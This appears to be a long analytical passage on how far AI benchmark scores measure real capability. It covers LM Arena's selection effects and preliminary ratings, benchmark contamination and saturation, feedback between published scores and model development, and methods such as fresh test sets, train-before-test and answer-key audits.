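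According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 the site has marked a rating as "preliminary" if the developer tested the model anonymously before release, and it keeps the mark until enough fresh votes arrive. How quickly the fresh votes remove the effect of luck depends on how the operators treat the old votes. If they pool the old and new votes, a 20-point excess due to luck falls to 10 points when the total number of votes has doubled and to 5 when it has quadrupled.

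Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later statement of the policy, also deals with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a model listed just before its public release must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. But developers may still test several variants privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked above all that Arena publish every result permanently. Without that, readers still can't tell whether a new rating is the only one the developer received or the best of 27.

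### Settings and compute

Two people can test the same model on the same questions and get different scores. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter attributes the gap to OpenAI having adjusted the test in o1's favour, in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

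The number of attempts per problem is one setting to check. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark on a single attempt. If the tester counts a problem as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Both scores are accurate, but a chart that uses the single-attempt score for last year's model and the five-attempt score for this year's would show progress even if the two models were equally capable.

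Users can also choose how long current models reason before answering, and longer reasoning uses more computation. Arena lists some models separately for each effort level, so Claude Opus 5 has one entry as "High" and another as "Max". It also notes when a model ran inside a particular harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. If each generation's published score comes from a higher effort level than the last, scores can rise with no change in the model itself. Customers who pay for the same effort do get the benefit, so the extra points aren't necessarily false. But the scores depend on both the model and its settings, so a series is comparable only if the settings stay the same or the analyst knows how they changed.

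The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, is also a setting. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let a provider choose it. An undated and apparently newer version omits the sentence that allowed this.

### Who saw the tasks first

Testing on Arena also shows developers what its users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

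To measure how much such data help, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. When 70% of the examples came from Arena, it won 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks, as one would expect if most of the improvement was specific to the benchmark. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result is not evidence about votes by people. That objection is somewhat overstated, since Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and Arena's, but the size of the gain could well differ on Arena itself.

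FrontierMath raised the question of access more directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had hired mathematicians to write very difficult problems for the benchmark. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it cited the model's FrontierMath result as evidence of a breakthrough. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3 came out. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems.

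The secrecy about OpenAI's funding and access is hard to defend, because readers of the o3 announcement could not take them into account. *The Benchmark Trap* treats the arrangement as a scandal that "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but nothing in that account, including the funding and access, shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Still, outsiders can't check a verbal promise not to train on them. Even a developer that keeps this promise could raise its score by using the problems to choose between variants or settings. An analyst can reasonably keep such a score in the data but should mark it and check whether the conclusions change without it.

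### A rising curve from a flat model

Selection can make published ratings rise from one generation to the next even when the models don't improve. Suppose all of a developer's models have a true rating of 1300 in every generation, with the usual standard error of 10. The developer tests one variant in the first generation, then 3, 10, 27 and 50 in later generations as competition grows, and publishes only the best rating each time. On average, the published ratings are 1300, 1308, 1315, 1320 and 1322.

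These gains come only from the growing number of tries, since neither capability nor benchmark-specific skill has changed since the beginning. They shrink from one generation to the next, much as they do when developers close a share of the remaining gap to a ceiling. An analyst who fitted that rule would therefore wrongly conclude that the loop was still climbing and about to settle a little higher.

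Record ratings climb in the same way even without private testing. After 27 releases of equally good models, the record will be 20 points too high on average.

Rivals who take the published ratings at face value will think they are falling behind, so a lead that began as luck can start a race. If they respond by practising for the leaderboard, their true ratings may rise through benchmark-specific skill, and the first developer will then have a real gap to close.

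An analyst can look for this kind of selection by comparing each model's rating on its release day with its rating from new votes a few months later. In the example, every generation's rating would fall back to about 1300, so ratings would no longer rise from one generation to the next.

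## Estimating the loop from past scores

Once an analyst has a series of comparable scores, a graph like Simon's square, with each generation's score along the bottom and the next generation's up the side, is enough for a first estimate of the loop. If developers close a constant share *k* of the gap to the ceiling, the points lie on a straight line:

*s*ᵢ₊₁ = *kL* + (1 − *k*)*s*ᵢ

The line has slope *m* = 1 − *k* and height *a* = *kL* at the left edge. It meets the diagonal at the fixed point, *a*/(1 − *m*). The invented scores from the earlier illustration (0.400, 0.675, 0.8125, 0.881 and 0.916) give a slope of 0.5 and a height of 0.475, so the fixed point is 0.475/0.5 = 0.95, the ceiling.

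Real scores contain errors, and dividing by 1 − *m* magnifies them. If an analyst has only the first three scores and the third is 2 percentage points too high, the estimated fixed point is 1.04, which is impossible. If the third score is 2 points too low, the estimate is 0.88. The problem is worse when progress is slow, because the slope is closer to 1. With *k* = 0.2, the first three scores would be 0.40, 0.51 and 0.598, and the same two errors would give estimates of 6.45 and 0.69.

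Measurement error also makes the fitted slope too shallow. If error accounts for half the variation in the scores on the horizontal axis, the fitted slope will be about half the true one. A true slope of 0.8 would look like 0.4, and developers would seem to close 60% of the gap each time instead of 20%. Error is most likely to make up this much of the variation near the ceiling, where true scores differ little.

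*The Benchmark Ceiling* distinguishes such random noise from systematic bias, such as that caused by contamination. Repeating a test reduces the noise but not the bias. A bias that is constant across generations moves the fixed point but does not change the slope, while a growing bias looks like progress.

### An S-curve without feedback

The obvious alternative to the loop is an S-curve, in which the score depends only on time and nobody responds to anything:

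*s*ₜ = *L*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *t* counts generations, *r* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling *L*. With *L* = 0.92, *r* = 1.2 and *t*₀ = 0.2, this curve passes within 1.3 percentage points of all five invented scores. That is about the standard error of a score near 80% on a 1,000-question test, so the analyst could not reject either curve, even though this one levels off at 0.92 and the other at 0.95.

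Low scores are more useful for telling an S-curve from feedback in which developers close a constant share of the gap each round. Gains on an S-curve grow until the score reaches half the ceiling, while gains from this kind of feedback are largest in the first round. But developers who start slowly and then take more interest in a benchmark would also produce an S-curve, so even a clear S does not rule out feedback.

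### Catching up on LM Arena

LM Arena ratings provide the closest thing to such a graph for real developers. Raman and colleagues assembled ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, and used the eight question categories available throughout. For 12 developers, they examined 106 occasions when a new model replaced the developer's top-rated one. In each category, they compared the improvement with the old model's gap to its best rival, after allowing for the developer's usual record in that category and for conditions across the category that quarter.

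A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, which is a catch-up coefficient of 0.48 (standard error 0.117). If we treat the process roughly as a loop, 52% of a gap remains after one release and 14% (0.52³) after three.

That reading assumes that the leader's rating stays fixed. If the leader instead gains 24 points between the trailing developer's releases, each new gap is 24 points plus 0.52 times the previous gap, and the gap settles at 50 points. With the same coefficient and a gain of 48 points, it would settle at 100. The coefficient also cannot be used to forecast anyone's rating, because Arena's scale has no ceiling and adding 100 points to every rating would leave the gaps unchanged.

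The leaderboard became more crowded near the top. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's gap to the 10th model shrank by 53%, to the 20th by 61%, and to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. A longer list could explain some of this. If ratings always followed the same bell curve, going from 100 models to 400 would shrink the gap to 10th place by about 18% and the gap to 50th place by about 27%.

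Luck can also make models appear to catch up. If a model's rating is too low by chance, its gap looks too large, and so does the improvement when a new model replaces it. Raman and colleagues subtracted the expected size of this effect, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. When they also split 116,257 comparisons randomly into halves and rated the same models from each half, luck alone produced a slope of about 0.10.

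Their correction removes errors in the ratings but not real variation between models. If each new model's strengths varied at random around its developer's average, the successor to a model that was unusually weak at coding would tend to be better at it, even if the developer ignored published scores.

Another calculation in the paper makes it doubtful that developers were responding to rivals. If developers closed 0.48 of the gap to the best rival, a new model's rating would be 0.52 times the old model's rating plus 0.48 times the rival's. The researchers estimated the two weights separately and got 0.36 for the old model and −0.08 for the rival (standard error 0.12). Developers improved most where their own last model had been weak, and a stronger rival did not predict a better successor. The calculation excludes anything that affected all categories in a quarter, so it could miss a response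 to a rival's overall lead. Raman and colleagues do not claim that evaluation caused the convergence they observed.

The coefficient was also unstable, rising from 0.455 for releases in 2025 to 0.849 for releases in 2026, so the share of a gap that remained after a release would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.15. A forecast based on the 2025 figure would have been wrong because, as Soros argued, people change how they respond.

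### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Ordinary benchmarks do have a ceiling, but models often reach it before an analyst has many points to plot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a longer series by joining many benchmarks together. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and α sets how quickly the score rises from there. A model that has taken only hard tests can then be compared with one that has taken only easy tests, as long as other models link the two.

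The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula doesn't set the scale's zero point or unit, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its α at 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated *C* of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to new results as they arrive and rescales the numbers. Because *C* is estimated only from benchmark scores, it can include gains from test preparation that helps on many benchmarks at once. In the earlier illustration, those gains would count as benchmark-specific skill.

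Among the best models, *C* rose by about 0.55 units a year in nearly a straight line. A steady rise like this would produce an S-curve on every benchmark without feedback from that benchmark's scores. If α were 4, the best score would go from 10% to 90% in two years. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, took about that long to saturate. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, says its makers finished it at the end of 2023 and models only really saturated it in the winter of 2025.

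The rise has not always been steady. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year, when models that reason at length before answering became common. Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace, and estimated that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. That finding is weak, because their method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

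The 1,324 scores also do not determine the curve's shape near the ceiling. When the researchers replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops abruptly at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about as well. If capability rose steadily, the straight-line version implies that scores would reach the ceiling without slowing down first. An analyst who estimates a fixed point from shrinking gains is therefore relying on a part of the curve that the data leave uncertain.

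### A test for benchmark optimisation

Ho and colleagues used their scale to check whether developers had optimised for particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had published a score on it. They then estimated each model's capability twice, once from nine of these benchmarks and once from ten others, all created in 2024 or later.

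The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers repeatedly split the benchmarks at random. On average, 22% of the random splits gave a difference at least as large, though the share ranged from 10% to 37% depending on which benchmark anchored the scale. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or selective reporting. The paper calls 0.12 units a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth, or about two and a half months.

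If the random differences follow a bell curve, a 22% chance implies a standard error of roughly 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted differences in both directions or only one. The true difference would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. That is six to eight months of progress, so the test would usually miss an advantage worth three months.

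Even a much larger version of the test would miss some kinds of optimisation. If preparation raised every model's score on a benchmark equally, the method would treat the benchmark as easier and leave the capability estimates unchanged. Practice for a reported coding benchmark may also help on an unreported one, which reduces the difference between the groups. Ho and colleagues also left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, to keep them from distorting the estimates. That was sensible for measuring general capability, but it removed some of the most likely cases of optimisation.

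### Forecasting FrontierMath

A correct forecast is better evidence for a curve than a good fit to scores the analyst has already seen. Forecasts of the best FrontierMath score can be checked against the result. That score was 2% until OpenAI reported 24% for o3 in December 2024. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 24% already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The final median forecast was 40%, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result as 40.7%.

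Forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. Models passed that level a year early and reached 94% by September 2026.

Neither the loop nor the S-curve would reliably have done better. The table shows each model's prediction for September 2026, based on the score at the end of 2025 and the score a year earlier, and assuming a ceiling of 100%. Because o3 appeared in December 2024, an analyst could have used either 2% or 24% as the earlier score.

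| Rule | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers close a constant share of the gap each year | 59% | 51% |
| S-curve | 91% | 55% |
| Actual score | 94% | 94% |

The constant-share rule's forecast was at least 35 points too low. Developers closed 22% or 39% of the gap during 2025, depending on the starting score, and then closed 90% of what remained in nine months.

One version of the S-curve came close, but that is only weak support for the curve. To get that version, an analyst at the end of 2025 would have had to choose the 2% score over the 24% score that replaced it within the same month. Once the ceiling is fixed, two scores determine each curve completely, so the fit leaves no score to test it against. OpenAI also had access to all but 50 of the problems, and the scores may not all come from the same test settings.

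### What studies of saturation measure

A single benchmark could be unusual, so it helps to look at many. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and classified 29 of them as saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

index = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/(standard error of the difference)

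A benchmark with an index of 0.7 or more counts as saturated. The researchers calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth scores 90%. The method treats the test as having 100 questions and gives an index of 0.78, so the test counts as saturated. With the real number of questions, the index would be almost zero.

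Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice mattered. When they used the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% remained in the same band out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also measures how closely scores are bunched, not whether they have settled. A benchmark on which five models all score 30% would count as saturated, even though their successors might score 60% next year. The paper calls bunching far below the ceiling "stagnation" and acknowledges that it is often difficult to distinguish from saturation.

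Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. After allowing for age, they found almost no relationship between how often developers report a benchmark and how saturated it is (a correlation of 0.05), although one would be expected if publication drives scores upwards. However, any benchmark they took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample has few rarely reported benchmarks for comparison. Keeping the test questions private also made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

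Models saturate some tasks before anyone publishes a score on them. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who worked on it at Epoch AI, says models had mastered many of the early tasks while he was still preparing the release. Developers cannot have been responding to MirrorCode scores then, although they may have been responding to other coding benchmarks.

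### Why scores alone do not reveal the two functions

A longer series of scores would reduce the noise, but it would still show only the combined rule φ(*f*(*s*)), which many different pairs of functions can produce. Developers who see the whole gap and close half of it will publish the same scores as developers who see only half the gap and close all of that half. Better information about the remaining errors might speed up the second group but not the first.

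Kwong leaves open how to determine the two functions, but suggests that researchers might infer them from historical data or derive them from expert opinion, and warns that the problem becomes acute with more than two variables. One advantage of expert opinion is that it can supply the missing variable *y*. If developers regularly reported what they believed about a benchmark, an analyst could estimate *f* by comparing their beliefs with the last score, and φ by comparing their beliefs with the next score.

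The FrontierMath survey provides some evidence about the cognitive function. Forecasts made after the o3 announcement were much higher than those made before it, so a published score apparently changed people's views. But the respondents were not necessarily the people deciding how to train the next model, so the survey provides little information about φ.

There may also be no feedback to find. If every developer quadruples its training compute between generations, on a schedule fixed years in advance, and each quadrupling halves the remaining gap, the scores will be exactly those of the reflexive illustration. An analyst would find the same slope and fixed point, even though published scores had no effect on development.

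Compute seems to account for much of the progress. From three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or roughly eight months of progress at the recent pace. They also estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5.

An analyst could control for compute and see whether past scores still predicted the next one. This would help, but the result would be inconclusive because controlling for compute could also remove part of the feedback. Investors may give more money to developers with high scores, and the developers may spend it on compute.

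### Experiments that would separate them

Isolating the feedback requires changing what developers read without changing the models they have built. An evaluator could do this by testing every model on 20 subjects of similar difficulty and publishing the results for ten chosen at random. More compute and better methods should raise scores in both groups. If later models gained 20 points on the published subjects and 14 on the others, the 6-point difference would estimate the effect of publication. This estimate would probably be too low, because preparation for one subject can help with another. Asking developers about their beliefs for both groups of subjects would show how much of the effect came through *f* and how much through φ.

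A natural experiment would need a similar interruption unrelated to the models, such as an evaluator losing its funding for some subjects but not others. This would allow the kind of causal study that Akhtar and colleagues call for, which compares different patterns of exposure.

LM Arena may already contain a weaker experiment, because chance errors in its ratings, such as the 17-point gap between two copies of the same Cohere model, are unrelated to the models' quality. Later votes can show which release-day ratings were too low, and an analyst could check whether the developers of those models made larger real improvements afterwards. If developers closed 0.48 of the published gap, a rating that was 10 points too low by chance would lead to 4.8 points of extra improvement.

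An effect of that size would be hard to detect. If the chance errors were typically 10 points and improvements varied by 30 points for other reasons, 106 releases would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.29. An 80% chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.48 would require around 300 releases. The real response might also be smaller, because a developer with good internal tests could recognise an unlucky rating and ignore it.

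## Testing whether high scores still measure capability

An analyst can't tell from published scores alone how much of each gain is improved capability, and needs other evidence. That evidence may be about levels ("this model will solve 92% of such problems") or rankings ("this model is better than that one"), and a benchmark can be a good guide to one but not the other.

### New questions of the same kind

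The simplest test is to write new questions that resemble the old ones as closely as possible and see whether models do worse on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) did this for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost ten years. The team took 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and had workers check the labels under the original instructions. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

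Chance in the choice of images could explain only about 1 point of this. The rest could be benchmark-specific skill, from models having adapted to the old test images, or the new images could be harder. Separating these causes requires results from many models. If a share *p* of every gain were benchmark-specific, each extra point on the old images would bring only 1 − *p* points on equally difficult new ones. Recht and colleagues found that each extra point brought 1.11 points. They concluded that the new images were harder, and reproduced the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

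A harder test can also spread good models further apart, so a slope above 1 does not quite rule out adaptation. The new images might, for example, cut every model's odds of a correct answer by the same proportion. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, so its odds fell by about 40%. The same cut would take the best model from 82.9% to 74.6%, about 2 points above its actual result. On that assumption, adaptation could explain those 2 points but not most of the drop.

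The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both sets of images, and the model that had been first came third. ImageNet scores were therefore a good guide to how models would rank on new photographs, even though they were a poor guide to accuracy.

Results for language models were less uniform. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The problem writers used no language models and matched the number of steps in the original problems. Other people asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old, so the new ones were probably no harder.

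Some models nevertheless did up to 8 percentage points worse on them. Phi and Mistral models scored lower at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. Unequal drops can change a ranking. A model that led by 5 points on GSM8K and then dropped 8 would end up 3 points behind a rival that had not dropped.

Memorisation seems to be only part of the cause. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability, a sign of having seen them, tended to have larger drops in score, but the correlation was just 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the right chains of reasoning for GSM8K from training data that didn't include the questions.

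### Newer models and coding tasks

Coding benchmarks are especially exposed to memorisation because many take their tasks from public software projects, where the human solution is also public. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which has since stopped serving as a test of the best models.

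*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination raises scores by removing contaminated tasks and recalculating the ten best results on two leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative falls, so an 11.8% fall would take an agent from 70% to about 62%. On SWE-bench Verified, the falls exceeded 20% for tasks that should take a person one to four hours and were below 10% for shorter tasks, which may be because memorization helps most where an agent would otherwise fail. The falls could overstate the benefit of contamination, because agents might have solved some of the removed tasks anyway.

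Rankings may be less distorted than the scores themselves. On Multi-SWE-bench, different agents built on the same underlying model lost nearly equal proportions of their scores, differing by at most 3.3 percentage points. But this doesn't show that the underlying models would keep the same order, and the entries on that leaderboard did not yet use models as advanced as GPT-5.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* offers a cleaner test for current models, with 100 newly written tasks, 76 of them private. But comparing scores on its public and private tasks would detect only large effects. For a model that solves 80% of both kinds, the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points, so a gap would have to be about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance.

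Mathematics competitions supply new questions every year without extra work by evaluators. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares 90 models' scores on the AIME 2025 problems with their scores on MATH-500, an older test. If models released after the competition had learned its problems, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. They did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (*p*-value 0.15). This is some reassurance that the models hadn't learned the AIME problems, but the comparison would miss preparation that had raised both scores.

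### Practice that new questions miss

A model's training data may omit a test question but include the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for such "semantic duplicates". They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming. No standard filter for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

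The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose equally on the other half, which was not used in training. On TrueDetective, a separate set of detective puzzles, accuracy stayed at about 28%.

An evaluator who wrote new MuSR questions in the original style would therefore probably have found no drop and concluded that the score was sound. To detect this kind of practice, the evaluator also needs a control benchmark that tests the same ability in a different form. TrueDetective was a weak control because guessing would score about 24% and a modest gain in reasoning might not have shown up. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend controls on which models already score well above chance.

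Even a small share of duplicated test problems in the training data can raise scores. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. When they added MuSR duplicates at that rate to the training data of three small models, the models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unseen MuSR questions than after training without the duplicates.

### Giving every model the same preparation

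Evaluators can also try to cancel out differences in preparation by giving every model the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K disappeared once all models had practised on the same material. That lead was more than twice the largest drop on GSM1k, although the two studies used different models. Both results can be right, because practice on school mathematics problems should help with GSM1k as well as GSM8K.

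Equal practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 models outperformed Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar amounts of computation, and Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with training computation at nearly the same rate. Equal practice also reduced the apparent gain since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computation to about a sixth of its original size.

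Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how far benchmarks agreed by using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have about 0. For example, the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so their tau is 1/3.

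Without equal practice, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52. Sixty-one models make 1,830 pairs, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically ranked about 440 pairs in opposite orders. After the researchers trained every model on practice material for each benchmark, tau rose to 0.76, which reduced the number of such pairs to about 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairings of benchmarks. Before this training, even benchmarks on the same subject often disagreed. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, for example, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

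Two benchmarks could agree because they measure the same irrelevant thing, so agreement alone does not show that they are valid. The researchers therefore compared the benchmark rankings with how well the models predicted text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. That agreement also rose after the extra training, from 0.48 to 0.74. For models without instruction training, how well they predicted new text before the extra training already agreed well with their benchmark rankings after it (0.78). The extra training apparently revealed an existing difference between the models.

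The choice of models and benchmarks may make the method look better than it is. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that different are easier to rank than closely matched leading models. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where training had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models had failed to improve.

Train-before-Test measures what a model could do after practice, which matters to a company that plans to adapt the model. A customer who will use the model as sold needs to know how it performs without that practice. The method requires practice material that many benchmarks lack, and some companies don't let outsiders train their models. If evaluators could apply it widely, it might also reduce developers' incentive to prepare models for the test, as in the tune-before-test equilibrium.

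Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, removed the need for a separate training set. In their method, a model first practises on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each test question 32 times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often, right or wrong, so the model practises on the test questions without seeing their answers. Wang and Heckel kept half of a mathematics test out of this practice, and models did almost as well on that half as on the other.

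This raised the correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests, from 0.58 to 0.91. It also nearly eliminated the 27-point average lead of models fine-tuned for reasoning over the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a similar comparison of Llama models, the fine-tuned version's score on one test fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, while the original's rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, so the original could evidently do much more mathematics than its first score reflected. A version of Qwen2.5-Math trained on a stronger model's answers kept its lead, so not every advantage comes from familiarity with the task.

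Rewarding the most common answer can also fail. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first step on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers. The method also doesn't suit programming, where agreement between attempts is a poor sign of correctness.

### Wrong answer keys and scores above the ceiling

Errors in an answer key distort scores even if nobody prepares for the test. In the invented example, 5% of the key's answers are wrong, so a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

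If the key is wrong on 5% of a test's questions, a model that gets every other question right but never matches the key's errors would score 95%, so a higher score is a warning sign. To score 97%, it would have to match the key on at least 40% of the faulty questions, or 2% of the whole test. It might have learned the key, made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it, or been lucky. If a 1,000-question test has 50 faulty questions, each with four options and no correct one, a model that guesses on all 50 would match the key about 12 or 13 times on average, and 20 or more times in only about 1.4% of cases. The analyst may also have overestimated the number of faults.

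Questions with wrong answers in the key can help to detect memorisation. A model that has learned only the subject should give answers that differ from the key on these questions. If a model answers the sound questions correctly but repeatedly gives the key's arbitrary wrong answers on the others, it was probably trained on the key.

In Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and their colleagues look for faulty questions by using statistics to flag those that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and people check. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. One benchmark accepted "$5" as an answer but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another example, corrections moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

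The 84% figure does not measure how many faults the method missed. The method may be worst at finding the faults most useful for detecting memorisation, because a question will look easy if many models have memorised its wrong answer key.

Faulty questions matter more as models improve. If 5% of questions are faulty and models always fail them, they account for a twelfth of the failures of a model that scores 40% and half the failures of one that scores 90%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports the same tendency among coding agents. Its makers reviewed all 731 public tasks in the benchmark's previous version, repaired 391 and discarded 89.

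Such corrections can change rankings as well as levels. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists original and revised scores for agents that combine a model with software for using tools. The leading agents' scores rose by about 6 to 14 percentage points. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 82.2% to 90.8% and stayed first. ForgeCode with Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 6.4 points and fell from second to fifth. Droid with GPT-5.3-Codex gained 12.2 points and climbed from seventh to second.

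### Comparing scores with results elsewhere

Even a sound score may not reliably predict performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compares models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on other tasks that were supposed to depend on it. A model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two, and the top three models were often different.

This disagreement between rankings is evidence against choosing a model by its common-sense score, but differences in training may explain part of it. The comparison included Pythia and OPT models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, alongside newer models that had. The rankings might have agreed better if all the models had been trained for the tests first.

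*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests models by having them translate text through a sequence of languages and back. It finds that reasoning benchmarks do not track ability across languages, and that performance collapses in languages with little training text. A reasoning score is therefore a poor guide for a company whose customers write in Yoruba. The paper's rankings agreed with users' votes on LM Arena, although style can also sway those votes.

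The most direct evidence would come from a trial on real work. A company could randomly assign jobs of the same kind to several models and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If models with higher scores did better work, the benchmark's ranking would be useful. Validating the scores themselves would take more evidence, because a score of 90% would have to correspond to a definite success rate at work. The trial should include models with a wide range of scores, since five models within 2 points of each other might show no relationship even if the benchmark predicted larger differences very well.

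### Targets that still carry information

High scores on famous benchmarks can still measure capability after researchers have targeted them. Critics of benchmarks often cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, but this is too strong if taken literally. Researchers had targeted ImageNet for almost ten years, and its ranking of models still carried over to new images. The GSM1k researchers did find signs of Goodhart's law in some lesser-known models near the top of a leaderboard, but even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

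Language-model rankings also remain somewhat informative when preparation is unequal. A tau of 0.52 means two benchmarks put about three quarters of model pairs in the same order, compared with half for unrelated rankings. ImageNet's ranking may have held up better because competitors mostly trained on the same images, while developers of language models choose their own training data. As in Hardt's analysis of retraining, a ranking can remain stable under strong feedback if the feedback affects everyone about equally.

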